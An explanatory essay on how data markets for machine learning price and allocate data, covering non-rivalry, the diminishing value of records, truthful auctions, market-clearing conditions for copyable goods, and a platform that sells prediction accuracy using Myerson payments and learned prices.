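# Data markets for machine learning: what changes when data can be sold to many buyers at once

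## What a data market sells and how buyers value it

In a data market, firms or people sell data such as sales logs, location histories, medical images and sensor readings. The buyers mostly want it to train or feed machine learning models. Snowflake Marketplace already lets data providers charge per query or per row, and Bright Data charges per thousand records, according to *Equilibrium Pricing in Oligopolistic Data Markets* (Ray Chaudhury, Garg and colleagues, 2026).

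Unlike a seller of trucks or wheat, a seller of data still has it after the sale and can sell all of it again to the next customer. Much of the standard economics of prices assumes that sellers give up what they sell, so economists and computer scientists have had to work out anew how to charge for data, who should get it and how to divide the money. Some would charge each buyer for the accuracy it gains, while others would post a price per record or rent out access without handing over a copy. They also disagree about whether a seller does better by serving every buyer or only a few.

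*A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2019) gives the example of retail shops that sell anonymized, minute-by-minute counts of the people who come through their doors. The buyers are logistics companies that want to forecast demand for inventory. Each shop's stream of counts is a feature, meaning one input variable (a column of numbers) that a model uses to make predictions, and the forecast is the buyer's prediction task. The shops collect this data anyway and don't know which companies' forecasts it might improve. A shop could sell its data directly, but the paper proposes a platform that takes in the features, fits the model itself and gives buyers only the predictions, so no buyer ever holds the shops' data.

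### Goods that a seller can sell twice

Economists classify goods by whether they are rival and whether they are excludable, as *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) explains. A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents anyone else from using it, and non-rival if one person's use leaves no less of it for others. A good is excludable if its owner can keep people who have not paid from using it. Rivalry depends only on technology, while excludability also depends on the law. Trucks are rival and excludable. A parking space at a shopping center is rival but in practice not excludable, because policing it would cost more than it is worth. Program code is non-rival, and copyright or encryption can make it excludable. Basic scientific research is neither rival nor excludable, which makes it a public good.

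Data, like program code, is non-rival, meaning that one firm's use leaves no less for others. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, contrast a kilogram of rice, which can be eaten only once, with a million labeled images, which any number of firms can use at the same time. They also think that data is easier to withhold than ideas are. Engineers take ideas with them when they change jobs, but a firm can encrypt a large dataset and monitor who accesses it. Carmakers, for example, keep their driving data private even though the machine learning methods they apply to it are public. How well this control works in practice is disputed. Non-rivalry is an idealization, as Romer says of designs, because copying does cost something, though the cost is trivial compared with that of producing the original.

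Access to data can be rival even when the records themselves are non-rival. Some data holders answer queries under differential privacy, a technique that adds noise to each answer so that nobody can pick out an individual's record. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that each query then uses up part of a fixed "privacy budget" and leaves fewer queries for everyone else.

Since the seller keeps the data, the terms of sale have to settle what the seller may do with it next. An exclusive sale gives the data to one buyer only, while a non-exclusive sale lets the seller sell the same data to others. Exclusivity is only a promise, and the buyer has to trust the seller to keep it. Jones and Tonetti even assume in their model that consumers who sell their data cannot commit to a single buyer.

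Buyers may care a good deal about that promise. Agarwal and colleagues mention a hedge fund that would pay a premium to be the only one with a particularly predictive dataset, although their model leaves such cases out. Economists call the loss a buyer suffers when a competitor gets the same data a negative externality. It differs from rivalry because the fund's copy stays complete and accurate however many other funds have one, even though the profit from trading on it shrinks.

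Copying also means that the sales that bring in the most revenue may not produce the most welfare. Revenue is the total that buyers pay. Welfare is the sum of all participants' values minus costs; payments cancel out because one side's loss is the other's gain. Suppose a shop's records are worth $10,000 to one logistics firm, $6,000 to a second and $2,000 to a third, and that extra copies cost nothing. Welfare is highest, at $18,000, when all three firms have the records. But if the shop must charge everyone the same price, it earns the most by charging $6,000 and selling to two firms. The third firm goes without data that would have cost nothing to supply. If the shop were instead selling a single truck that the firms valued at the same amounts, it could charge $10,000, and that sale would maximize both revenue and welfare.

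### What a record is worth

Buyers want data such as foot-traffic counts because it improves their predictions. Agarwal and colleagues therefore base a buyer's value on the gain in prediction accuracy, not on any particular dataset. In their model, the value is a dollar amount per unit of accuracy multiplied by the accuracy reached. Accuracy can be measured from the level that guessing would achieve, so that being right half the time on an evenly balanced yes-or-no question counts as zero. The dollar amount varies a lot between buyers, but a firm can often work out its own from its accounts. If being 10% over or under capacity costs a logistics company $10,000 a week, it might offer $1,000 for each percentage point of forecasting accuracy.

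*Revenue-Optimal Pricing for Budget-Constrained Buyers in Data Markets* (Ray Chaudhury, Garg and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard statistical model to determine how much accuracy a set of records adds. The buyer wants to estimate an unknown quantity, such as next week's demand in a region. Before buying data, it describes its belief about that quantity with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, whose variance measures its uncertainty. Each record equals the true quantity plus Gaussian noise that is independent across records. The precision of an estimate or a record is one over its variance, so a very noisy record has low precision.

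Under these assumptions precisions add up. (The logarithm of a bell curve is a parabola, and its curvature is the precision. Bayes' rule multiplies the curves together, which adds the parabolas.) A buyer that starts with prior precision $t$ and buys records whose precisions sum to $P$ ends with precision $t + P$ and variance $1/(t+P)$. The fall in variance is

$$\frac{1}{t} - \frac{1}{t + P}.$$

Suppose the prior variance is 1, so that $t = 1$, and each record has a precision of 0.1. Each record then has a noise variance of 10, so a single record provides little information.

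| Records bought | Precision | Variance | Fall in variance from the last ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | – |
| 10 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 30 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The records are equally good, but later ones are worth less because the buyer already knows more when they arrive. The first reduces the variance by 0.091, and the eleventh reduces it by only 0.024.

This pattern depends on using variance to measure value. If value is proportional to precision, which is the main assumption in both 2026 papers by Ray Chaudhury and coauthors, every record adds the same 0.1 and returns do not diminish. With entropy, the measure of uncertainty from information theory, returns diminish more slowly than with variance. The gain is $\ln(t+P) - \ln t$, or 0.69 for the first ten records and 0.41 for the next ten. In their equilibrium paper, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues treat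 the choice of measure as harmless, because a buyer that spends a fixed budget to get as much accuracy as possible will pick the same records under all three.

That is right for such a buyer, but not for one that values the money it doesn't spend. Suppose a logistics firm values each one-unit reduction in variance at $1,000, and a shop charges $20 a record. The first record is worth about $91 to the firm, the twelfth about $22 and the thirteenth just under $20, so the firm stops at twelve. If its value were proportional to precision, every record would be worth the same, and the firm would want either all the records it could afford or none. A seller that sets prices on the linear model may therefore overestimate how much its customers will order.

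The Gaussian assumption is strong, as *How to Sell High-Dimensional Data Optimally* (2025) acknowledges, but it is plausible when the unknown quantity is an aggregate of many data points, because such totals tend toward a bell curve. Regional demand, the sum of thousands of separate orders, seems to fit.

Retail forecasting also provides some evidence on diminishing returns. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019) studied proprietary Amazon sales data in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*. Theory led them to expect forecast errors to shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of time periods, and likewise for the number of products. (The Gaussian model gives the same square root once the purchased records outweigh the prior, since the typical error is the square root of the variance.) Longer histories improved the forecasts, but adding more products had essentially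 no effect. In the model, a record's precision depends on both the record and the task, and records about other products seem to have had a precision close to zero for a given product's forecast.

### Overlap, and the trouble with trying before buying

Independent noise is a reasonable assumption for some combinations of data. Sales logs, search volumes and pre-order counts all track demand for a product, and Ray Chaudhury and colleagues point out that their errors have separate causes. But counts from two shops on the same street share many errors, because rain empties both shops and a street festival fills both, regardless of regional demand. Averaging the counts does not remove these shared errors.

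Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. A group of $n$ equally good shops, where the errors of any two have correlation $r$, is equivalent to $n/(1 + (n-1)r)$ independent shops. With $r = 0.5$, two shops count as 1.33 and ten count as 1.8, and no number of shops counts as 2. With $r = 1$, the second shop's file duplicates the first and adds nothing.

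Datasets can also be worth more together than apart. Suppose one counter at a shopping center logs people entering and another logs people leaving. Neither log alone is much use for working out how many people are inside, but the two together give the number. Economists call datasets substitutes when having one lowers the value of the other, and complements when having one raises the value of the other. The same pair can be partly both. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) constructs two signals, each with one part that duplicates the other signal and one part that is useless until a buyer combines it with its counterpart. Whether the pair behaves as substitutes or complements then depends on which part of the prediction is worth more to the buyer.

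A shop's records therefore have no single value, even to one buyer. The file might be worth $1,000 to a logistics firm that has no other data and $50 to the same firm a week later, after it has bought the counts from the shop next door.

The buyer usually cannot work out either number in advance. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of satellite images that may predict the price of some financial instrument very well but not help at all with a demand forecast. The buyer has to fit a model to the images to find out. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* compares data to a used car, whose quality a buyer cannot see either. But a free sample of data, unlike a test drive, is already useful, and a generous enough sample removes the reason to pay. One way around the problem is for a platform to let buyers bid on accuracy, which they can value, and charge them for the accuracy they get.

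### Mechanisms and truthful bids

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' bids or reports into an allocation (who gets what) and payments. It is truthful if no participant gains by misreporting its value or cost. Truthfulness matters because a seller or platform can seldom observe what a purchase is worth to a buyer, and if buyers profit from understating this value, the goods may go to buyers who value them less.

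The classic example is a sealed-bid sale of one physical item, such as a truck worth $10,000, $8,000 and $5,000 to three firms. If the winner pays its own bid, the first firm would gain nothing by winning at $10,000, so it should bid a little more than it expects the others to offer. If it bids just over $7,500 and the second firm bids $7,800, the truck goes to the second firm, which values it less.

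In a second-price auction the highest bidder still wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A firm's bid therefore affects whether it wins but not the price it pays. Let $v$ be the truck's value to the firm and $h$ the highest bid among the others. If $v$ is above $h$, bidding $v$ wins the truck at price $h$, which is less than it is worth to the firm. Bidding less either wins at the same price or loses a profitable purchase. If $v$ is below $h$, bidding $v$ loses, and the firm could win only by paying more than the truck is worth to it. No bid does better than $v$ whatever the others do, so firms don't have to guess each other's plans.

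With honest bids, the first firm gets the truck and pays $8,000. This maximizes welfare but not revenue, since a seller who knew all three values could have charged nearly $10,000. Bidders can also collude to push the price down, and a dishonest seller can push it up with a fake bid just below the highest. The price equals the loss that the winner's presence causes the other bidders, because without the first firm, the second would have had a truck worth $8,000 to it.

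Online advertising auctions use variants of this rule, and Agarwal and colleagues note two reasons why it suits them. Only one advertisement can fill a given slot at a given moment, and advertisers can base their bids on past click rates. Neither condition holds for a shop's foot-traffic file. The logistics firms have no track record on which to base a bid, and the shop can give every bidder a copy, so there is no losing bid to set the price under the second-price rule.

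## Which ordinary market results fail when a good can be copied

### Auctions without a losing bidder

Suppose a logistics company values a shop's foot-traffic file at $10,000, a restaurant chain values it at $6,000 and a bus operator values it at $5,000. Copies cost nothing to make, and for now assume that none of the three minds who else has the file. If the shop holds a second-price auction for one copy, the logistics company wins and pays $6,000. If it auctions two copies under the same rule, each winner pays the highest losing bid, so the logistics company and the restaurant chain each pay $5,000. If it offers three copies, everyone wins, no bid loses, and the price is zero.

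| What the shop offers | Who gets the file | Price | Revenue | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, by auction | Logistics company | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Two copies, by auction | Logistics company, restaurant chain | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| Three copies, by auction | All three | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| Unlimited copies at a posted price of 5 | All three | 5 | 15 | 21 |

The same zero price arises in any auction that uses the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payment, which charges each participant the loss that its presence causes all the others. The winner of a truck pays because somebody else goes without it. When there is a copy for everyone, nobody goes without, so nobody pays. Honest bidding is still the best policy and the data still goes wherever it has value, but the seller earns nothing.

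The shop can bring back a losing bidder by offering fewer copies than it has customers, but shutting out the bus operator loses 5 of welfare and saves no cost. The shop must also promise not to sell more copies later. Unlike a dealer who has sold its only truck, the shop can still make a third copy for free after selling two, and the bus operator would still pay for it. Bidders who expect this have a reason to bid low and wait.

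With a posted price of 5, all three buy and the shop earns 15. No other single price earns more (6 brings in 12, and 10 brings in 10). Buyers have no reason to misreport anything, since each only decides whether to buy. But the shop needs a fair idea of what the file is worth to its customers, which is what a seller would normally use an auction to find out. If it guesses wrong and charges 7, it sells only one copy. It is partly luck that the best price here serves everyone. In the earlier example of the three logistics firms, the best single price left one out.

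### Prices that only cover the cost of a copy

In a competitive market, sellers undercut each other until the price falls to marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. This is efficient for trucks, because a firm then buys a truck exactly when it is worth more to the firm than the steel and labor that go into it. Truck makers can stay in business at such prices because marginal cost usually rises with output. The last truck sells for what it cost to make, but earlier ones sell for more than they cost, and the difference helps pay for the factory.

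The marginal cost of most data products is about zero (Liu, Ma and Veldkamp, 2025, *Data sales and data dilution*). It also doesn't rise with output, so a price equal to marginal cost leaves no margin on earlier copies. Once a file exists, a price of zero is efficient, but it brings in no revenue to cover the cost of collecting the data. Romer (1990) concluded more generally that competitive prices cannot cover the cost of creating a non-rival input.

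Suppose the foot-traffic file costs 12 to collect and is worth 21 to the three buyers together, so collecting it adds 9 to welfare. At a price of zero the shop would lose 12, so it wouldn't collect the file. At a price of 5 it makes a profit of 3 and all three buyers still get a copy. If the file cost 18 to collect, it would still be worth making, but no single price brings in more than 15, so nobody would make it. The shop could cover the cost only by charging the buyers different amounts, for example 9, 5 and 4.

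This problem is much more serious for data that somebody produces to sell, such as medical images that doctors have labeled by hand, than for data that sellers would collect anyway. The shops in Agarwal and colleagues' example count their visitors whether or not they sell the counts, so they have no collection cost to recover.

*Data Neutrality, Data Supply, and Market Competition* (Fang and Kim, 2026) studies rules that widen access to a platform's data. In the model, strong rules intensify competition among the firms that use the data but weaken the platform's incentive to refine and produce it. The market can end up with less data, and that loss can outweigh the gain from competition.

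Economists often judge how competitive a market is by the markup, meaning how far price exceeds marginal cost. Liu and colleagues argue that regulators cannot use markups this way in data markets. A seller that charges 5 and barely recovers its collection costs has the same markup as a monopolist that charges 5 for data it collected for free, because marginal cost excludes the cost of collection.

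### Supply and demand

A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices at which every buyer gets the bundle it most wants within its budget, and demand equals supply. *How to Price Data* (Kulkarni, Shahkar and Mehta, 2026) shows why this is hard to apply to data. If two buyers with budgets of \$1 and \$2 want a piece of land, it sells out at a price of \$3, with one third going to the first buyer and two thirds to the second. If the seller has a dataset instead, a price of \$3 gives the same fractions and the same revenue. But at \$2 the richer buyer gets the whole dataset, the poorer buyer gets half, and the seller still earns \$3. (The paper gives both buyers a full copy at \$2, which the poorer one can't afford.) Total demand is now one and a half datasets, but nothing is scarce because the data can be copied, so it isn't obvious what demand should equal.

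Part of the appeal of competitive equilibrium is that, under standard assumptions, no reallocation could help one person without hurting another. Jain and Vazirani (2010), in *Equilibrium Pricing of Semantically Substitutable Digital Goods*, point out that this standard is useless for goods with unlimited copies, because only an allocation that gives everybody everything can meet it. Any positive price that stops somebody from buying a good therefore violates the standard.

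Jain and Vazirani proposed a different market-clearing condition for digital goods. The market for songs clears if at least one customer buys each song in full and no customer wants more at the going price. Two customers who each buy half a song don't meet the first requirement. Jain and Vazirani proved that such prices exist and recovered part of the efficiency result: the allocation of ordinary goods such as bread is efficient if the digital side of the economy is held fixed. Their proof covers goods that are close substitutes within a category, such as songs or films, and assumes strict copyright enforcement and one price per category. They explicitly exclude software and financial advice, and a dataset that nobody else can match probably falls outside the proof for the same reason.

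Ray Chaudhury (2025), in *Towards Equilibrium Theory in Data Markets*, carries this idea over to datasets that buyers can purchase in part. For an ordinary good $j$ with supply $s_j$, the amounts $x_{i,j}$ that the buyers $i$ demand must add up to the supply. For data, only the largest single demand has to match it:

$$\max_i x_{i,j} = s_j.$$

Every record on offer then reaches at least one buyer, just as an ordinary good in equilibrium sells out.

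One of Ray Chaudhury's examples for ordinary goods shows how copying changes the equilibrium. A large firm has a budget of 1 and two small firms have 0.25 each. The large firm gets a value of 3 from all of good A and 1 from all of good B, while each small firm gets 1.5 and 1. If the goods are rival, the equilibrium prices are 1 for A and 0.50 for B. The large firm buys A and the small firms split B. If A and B are datasets, which can be sold to every firm, the prices are 0.75 and 0.25. The large firm now gets 4 units of value per dollar from either dataset and buys both. Each small firm gets 2 per dollar from A and 4 from B, so it buys all of B. Every firm spends its whole budget in both cases, so the sellers' combined revenue stays at 1.5, but the large firm's value rises from 3 to 4 and each small firm's rises from 0.5 to 1.

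Under the new rule an equilibrium always exists and its prices are unique, as with rival goods. But averaging two equilibrium allocations may not give another equilibrium. For example, Alice may hold all of a dataset in one equilibrium while Bob holds all of it in another, but if each holds half, the market does not clear. Economists find equilibria for rival goods by solving a convex optimization problem, and nobody had found a similar method for data when Ray Chaudhury presented these results in December 2025. However, an auction-style algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium in a reasonable time.

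These guarantees assume that noise is Gaussian and independent across records, so that precisions add up, and that buyers spend a fixed budget on as much accuracy as they can get. The proof doesn't cover records with shared errors, such as those from two shops on the same street, or buyers that value unspent money.

### The revenue that market clearing leaves behind

When buyers of rival goods do care about leftover money, sellers also earn the most revenue at clearing prices. Ray Chaudhury and colleagues, in their paper on revenue, give an example where this fails for data. One buyer values a dataset at 2 and has a budget of 2. Each of the other $n-1$ buyers has a value and a budget of 1.9. At a price of 2, only the top buyer buys the whole dataset, the market clears, and the seller earns 2. At 1.9, everybody buys. The paper gives the revenue at this price as $1.9(n-1)$, but that leaves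 out the top buyer, who also pays 1.9, so the total is $1.9n$. With ten buyers, the seller would earn 19, compared with 2 at the clearing price. If the good were a single truck, the seller could earn at most 2.

A price of 1.9 fails to clear the market because buyers in this version of equilibrium decide how much they want without considering how much exists. The top buyer gains on every unit it buys at 1.9, so it wants to spend its full budget of 2, which would pay for about 1.05 datasets. Demand then exceeds supply. Letting buyers ignore supply makes sense for wheat, because a buyer can use an extra 5%, but an extra 5% of a dataset could only be records that the buyer already has. Ray Chaudhury, Garg and colleagues (2026) note in *Non-Linear Pricing Restores Tractability for a Data Seller* that such duplicates do not reduce a buyer's uncertainty any further.

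Ray Chaudhury and colleagues therefore also consider a supply-aware equilibrium, in which no buyer asks for more records than a dataset contains. They prove that if values are linear in the data bought, some revenue-maximizing set of per-record prices always clears the market in this sense. The proof starts from any prices and considers a dataset that no buyer takes in full. Every buyer interested in that dataset must be short of money, so the seller can lower its price until one of them can afford everything it wants. Revenue does not fall, because the interested buyers still spend their whole budgets and no other buyer pays less. For example, suppose two buyers each value a dataset at 2 but have only 1 to spend. At a price of 2, each buys half and the seller earns 2. If the price drops to 1, each buys the whole dataset and the seller still earns 2.

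The repair makes market clearing much less informative, though. In the example with values of 2 and 1.9, the top buyer takes exactly one full copy at any price from 0 to 2, so all of those prices now clear the market. The seller can use market clearing to rule out prices above 2, but no longer to decide what to charge.

Kulkarni and colleagues drop the requirement that supply equal demand and require only stability, meaning that no seller can earn more by changing its own price and every buyer gets the best bundle it can afford. In their model, all buyers value the datasets alike and differ only in their budgets and in the minimum amount of data they need. Whether stable prices exist depends on how the datasets combine.

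- **Complements.** Drug companies testing a vaccine need patient records from several hospitals in fixed proportions. Stable prices always exist here, and an algorithm can find them efficiently. The best of them maximize both the buyers' welfare and the sellers' total revenue, and give every hospital the same revenue. A likely reason for this stability is that a hospital cannot take customers from the others by cutting its price.
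- **Substitutes.** Several sellers each label a different part of a public text collection, and the values of the parts add up. Stable prices may not exist even with two sellers, and the sellers can end up in repeated price wars.

This is consistent with Ray Chaudhury's existence result for additive values. Market-clearing prices exist in that case, but some seller may profit by charging a different price. Ray Chaudhury and colleagues note in their equilibrium paper that no seller could profit this way if the goods were rival and values were additive.

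### When one purchase changes the value of another

The examples so far assume that the logistics company's copy is worth 10 no matter who else has one. Analyses of second-price auctions and competitive equilibrium normally make the same assumption about goods, and for trucks it is usually close enough. Suppose the three buyers compete, and a copy is worth 4 less to its holder for every other buyer that also has one. Buyers without a copy lose nothing. If only the logistics company has a copy, welfare is 10. If the restaurant chain has one too, welfare is 6 + 2 = 8, and if all three have copies it is −3. Giving everybody a copy is the worst of these outcomes, even though copies are free. In *Equilibrium of Data Markets with Externality*, Hossain and Chen (2024) analyze markets where sellers post fixed prices and purchases harm other buyers in this way, and they describe the outcomes without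 intervention as bleak.

One buyer's purchase can also help other buyers. A data source often has to spend effort to produce accurate records, and will do so only if somebody pays for it. *Competitive Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources* (2019) shows that when one buyer pays a source to take more care, the other buyers of the same data benefit for free.

Suppose a survey firm will double-check its records if its two customers pay a total of \$100 extra, and checking is worth \$80 to each of them. Checking is worthwhile because it is worth \$160 in total. The customers might pay \$50 each, or one might pay \$30 and the other \$70. In each case neither gains by paying less, because the firm would then stop checking. But it is also an equilibrium for both to pay nothing, since neither would pay \$100 alone. Theory therefore doesn't determine which outcome to expect. *Failure of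 Equilibrium Selection Methods* (2020) proves that this kind of ambiguity is built into such markets, at least when each buyer's payoff falls one for one with what it pays. Two standard refinements for selecting one equilibrium from many do not remove it.

A data purchase can help or harm others, depending on who already knows what. *A Game-Theoretic Principle for Pricing Data as a Commodity* (2025) models players who bet on a random process and have seen different amounts of its history. Well-informed players sometimes compete, which can benefit the uninformed, and sometimes jointly exploit the least informed player. In some cases a player can give its data away without losing anything, and some trades are worthwhile only in larger markets. The price of a dataset in this model therefore depends on all the players, as well as on the dataset and its buyer.

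### Data that is partly used up

Some of the ordinary results hold again when using the data depletes something. The clearest case is the privacy budget that *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes, which shrinks with every query. Under the simplest accounting, the privacy losses of separate answers add up. Suppose a hospital allows a total loss of 1 and sells counts, such as the number of patients with a given diagnosis. To release a count with a privacy loss of $\varepsilon$, it has to add random noise with an average size of $1/\varepsilon$. If one buyer uses the whole budget on one count, that count is off by about one patient on average. If ten buyers each ask a different question and share the budget equally, each count has a loss of 0.1 and is off by about ten. With more careful accounting, the noise grows only with roughly the square root of the number of answers, but more questions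 still make each answer less accurate.

Here one buyer's use does leave less for the others, so it makes sense again to add up demands and compare them with a fixed supply. Suppose the hospital's remaining budget allows one more useful answer, and the logistics company, the restaurant chain and the bus operator want different answers, worth 10, 6 and 5 to them respectively. A second-price auction sells the logistics company its answer for 6. VCG payments are also positive, because answering one buyer's question uses up budget that could have gone to the others.

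The rivalry applies only to new questions. If all three buyers want the same count, the hospital can compute it once, add the noise once and sell the result three times with no further loss of privacy. The finished answer is as easy to copy as the foot-traffic file, so the auction price drops back to zero.

Hidden test sets also lose value with use. A company may keep test questions secret and charge developers to score their models on them. Each score reveals a little about the answers, and after enough submissions a high score may show only that the developer has tuned its model to that test.

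## Selling accuracy to every buyer

A shop that limits the number of copies of its foot-traffic file can make buyers compete, but some of them then go without data that would have cost nothing to supply. Agarwal and colleagues propose limiting the quality each buyer gets instead of the number of copies. Their platform serves every logistics company that bids, and a company that bids less gets a less accurate forecast. Each bid affects only the bidder's own forecast, so the platform can get companies to pay without excluding any of them.

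Each company submits a single bid for accuracy, which it can value, and lets the platform choose the data. It pays only for the improvement in accuracy that the platform measures, so it pays nothing for data that doesn't help.

*A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) describes another way to sell accuracy. The seller shares part of the data, both sides see how well a model trained on it performs, and the seller then prices the rest. The buyer gets some evidence before paying, but the seller gives up a useful sample, and the buyer still has to guess how much the remaining data will improve the model.

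### From bid to forecast

The platform deals with one company at a time.

1. It sets a price per unit of accuracy before the company arrives. If the price depended on the company's own bid, the company could lower it by bidding less.
2. The company submits its prediction task, such as a record of past demand, along with its bid.
3. If the bid is at least the price, the platform uses the shops' data as it is. If the bid is lower, the platform degrades all the features. It can add random noise to each count, in proportion to the gap between price and bid. For yes-or-no data it can mask entries instead, keeping each one with a probability equal to the bid divided by the price.
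4. It trains a model on part of the company's records and measures the accuracy gain on the rest.
5. It collects a payment based on the bid and the gain, and divides the money among the shops.
6. It updates the price for the next company.

A full unit of accuracy takes a forecast from guessing to perfection. A company that would pay \$1,000 per percentage point therefore values a full unit at \$100,000, which the examples below write as 100.

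### What each buyer pays

The payment follows a rule that the economist Roger Myerson published in 1981. Let $h(z)$ be the accuracy gain that a bid of $z$ would bring, with the price and the task held fixed. A company that bids $b$ pays

$$b \cdot h(b) - \int_0^b h(z)\,dz,$$

which is its bid times the gain it gets, minus the total of the gains at all lower bids.

Suppose the price is 100 and the gain is $0.8 \times \min(b/100, 1)$, so even undamaged data closes only 80% of the gap to a perfect forecast. A company with a value of 60 has these options:

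| Bid | Accuracy gain | Worth to the company | Payment | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.24 | 14.4 | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| 60 | 0.48 | 28.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| 80 | 0.64 | 38.4 | 25.6 | 12.8 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 48.0 | 40.0 | 8.0 |

The company does best by bidding its true value, 60 per unit of accuracy. Under the formula, it pays for each small step of accuracy at the lowest bid that would have secured it. The price rises from almost nothing for the first steps to 60 per unit for the last, an average of 30, so the company pays 30 × 0.48 = 14.4. Raising its bid to 100 would get it 0.32 more accuracy, worth 19.2 to it, but would cost 25.6 more. Bidding 30 would save it 10.8 but lose it accuracy worth 14.4.

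A bid above 100 gets the same accuracy at the same cost as a bid of 100. Even the highest bidders pay 40 for a gain of 0.8, or 50 per unit, so nobody pays the price of 100 per unit.

The second-price auction follows the same rule. A bidder's share of the truck jumps from 0 to 100% at the highest rival bid, so the winner pays that amount. On the platform, a price set in advance replaces the highest rival bid.

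Agarwal and colleagues prove that some payment rule makes honest bidding best if and only if a higher bid never lowers the gain in accuracy. The rule above works whenever this condition holds. A company that bids above its value pays more for the extra accuracy than it is worth to the company, and one that bids below its value misses accuracy it could have bought for less than its worth.

The condition is also necessary. Suppose a bid of 40 brought a gain of 0.5 and a bid of 60 only 0.4. A company with a value of 60 would get accuracy worth 6 less to it by bidding 60 instead of 40, so the platform would have to charge at least 6 less for the higher bid to keep it honest. A company with a value of 40 would lose only 4 from the same drop in accuracy. It would therefore bid 60 and come out ahead by at least 2, so no payment rule can keep both companies honest.

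Agarwal and colleagues consider the condition mild, because noisier data should not improve predictions. That is usually right, but a model with many features and a short history can overfit, and a little noise in its inputs may then improve its forecasts. To handle this, the platform could give each bidder the best forecast available at its bid or any lower bid. It already has to train the model at several noise levels, because the payment depends on the gains at lower bids.

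The same kind of rule works in reverse for sellers whose costs are private. In *From Fairness to Truthfulness*, Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy (2025) propose paying each seller its reported cost plus an integral over all the higher costs it might have reported. They prove that no truthful rule can pay sellers less and still cover their costs.

### Learning the price

Revenue suffers if the price is too high, because most companies then get heavily degraded data and pay little. It also suffers if the price is too low, because companies can get full accuracy with bids far below their values. The platform doesn't know those values in advance, so it learns from the bids using a method called multiplicative weights.

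The platform starts with a list of candidate prices, each with a weight of 1, and picks one at random with probability proportional to its weight. After a company bids, the platform works out what each candidate would have earned. It can do this even for prices it didn't use, because an honest bid doesn't depend on the price. It then increases each candidate's weight in proportion to those earnings.

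Suppose the candidate prices are 30, 60 and 100, the highest possible bid is 100, and the company with a value of 60 arrives. With the gain curve from the example, the three prices would have earned 12, 24 and 14.4, or 0.12, 0.24 and 0.144 as fractions of the highest possible bid. With a step size of 0.5, the weights become 1.06, 1.12 and 1.072, and the chance of using 60 next time rises from 33.3% to 34.4%. One company changes the chances only slightly, but a price that keeps earning more than the others is eventually used most of the time.

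Agarwal and colleagues measure the result by regret, which is the revenue that the best fixed price would have earned, looking back, minus what the platform earned. The total weight of all the candidates limits how far the platform can fall behind, since that total grows only as fast as the platform's own expected earnings and can never be less than the weight of the best candidate. With $K$ candidates, $N$ companies and step size $\delta$, the average shortfall per company, as a fraction of the highest bid, is at most

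$$\frac{\ln K}{\delta N} + \delta.$$

The best step size is $\sqrt{\ln K / N}$, which makes the shortfall at most $2\sqrt{\ln K/N}$. As $N$ grows, the platform also needs a finer grid of candidates so that one is always close to the best price, which makes the final bound of order $\sqrt{\log N / N}$. This bound holds for any sequence of companies, even one chosen to mislead the platform. It doesn't depend on the number of features, because the platform learns a single price however many shops take part.

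The guarantee is useful only with many buyers. With 100 candidates and 10,000 companies, the average shortfall is at most 4.3% of the highest possible bid. With 100 companies the limit rises to 43%, which is too loose to be of much use. Actual losses may be much smaller, but a regional market for demand forecasts might not attract 10,000 buyers before the shops' data goes stale.

*Learn then Decide* (2025) proposes a different way for sellers of whole datasets to learn a price. The seller first runs an auction among the buyers who are present. Each buyer's price depends only on the others' bids, and the buyer must buy if its bid is at least that price. The seller then posts the highest of those prices to everyone who comes later. Over $T$ successive datasets, the regret is of order $(\log T)^2/\sqrt{T}$.

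### What a single price misses

The regret bound compares against the best *single* price, which can be a poor benchmark. Agarwal and colleagues give an example with two tasks and two features, where each feature predicts one task perfectly and is useless for the other.

Suppose bakery counts matter only to ten flour distributors, who each value them at 100, and gym counts matter only to ten drinks companies, who each value them at 50. If the platform prices the features separately, it can charge 100 for the bakery data and 50 for the gym data and earn 1,500. If it has to charge one price for accuracy, it earns 1,000 whether that price is 100 or 50. The gap grows with the variety of tasks. With ten groups of equal size, whose buyers value their data at 100, 50, 33.3 and so on down to 10, separate prices earn about 2.9 times as much as the best single price.

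A platform with 50 features and 100 candidate prices for each would have $100^{50}$ possible price lists to compare. Earlier work had shown that when goods overlap, learning good prices is computationally intractable even if buyers' valuations are quite simple. Agarwal and colleagues therefore treat all the features as one stock of information and adjust its quality with a single number. This is reasonable if most tasks draw on similar data, as demand forecasts for neighboring regions probably do, but much less attractive for a general marketplace that serves hedge funds, retailers and power companies from the same catalog.

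### Whether worse versions earn more

Degrading data on purpose saves the seller no money, since good data costs no more to copy than bad data. In the example, undamaged data would have been worth 48 to the company with a value of 60. It got a forecast worth 28.8 instead, and nobody else gained the 19.2 difference.

Degradation does not raise revenue in the example, though raising revenue is the usual argument for it. A company that bids 60 gets 60% of the full gain and pays 14.4. It would get the same gain and pay the same amount, on average, if the platform drew a price at random between 0 and 100 and offered undamaged data at that price. The price would be below 60 in 60% of draws, and those prices would average 30, so the expected payment is 0.6 × 30 × 0.8 = 14.4. The revenue from degraded data is therefore an average of the revenues from many posted prices, so it can't exceed the revenue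 from the best posted price.

With three companies whose values are 100, 60 and 50, the difference is large:

| What the platform does | Revenue | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Adds noise for bids below 100 | 64.4 | 128.8 |
| Adds noise for bids below 60 (the best such price) | 64.7 | 161.3 |
| Sells only undamaged data, at 50 per unit | 120.0 | 168.0 |

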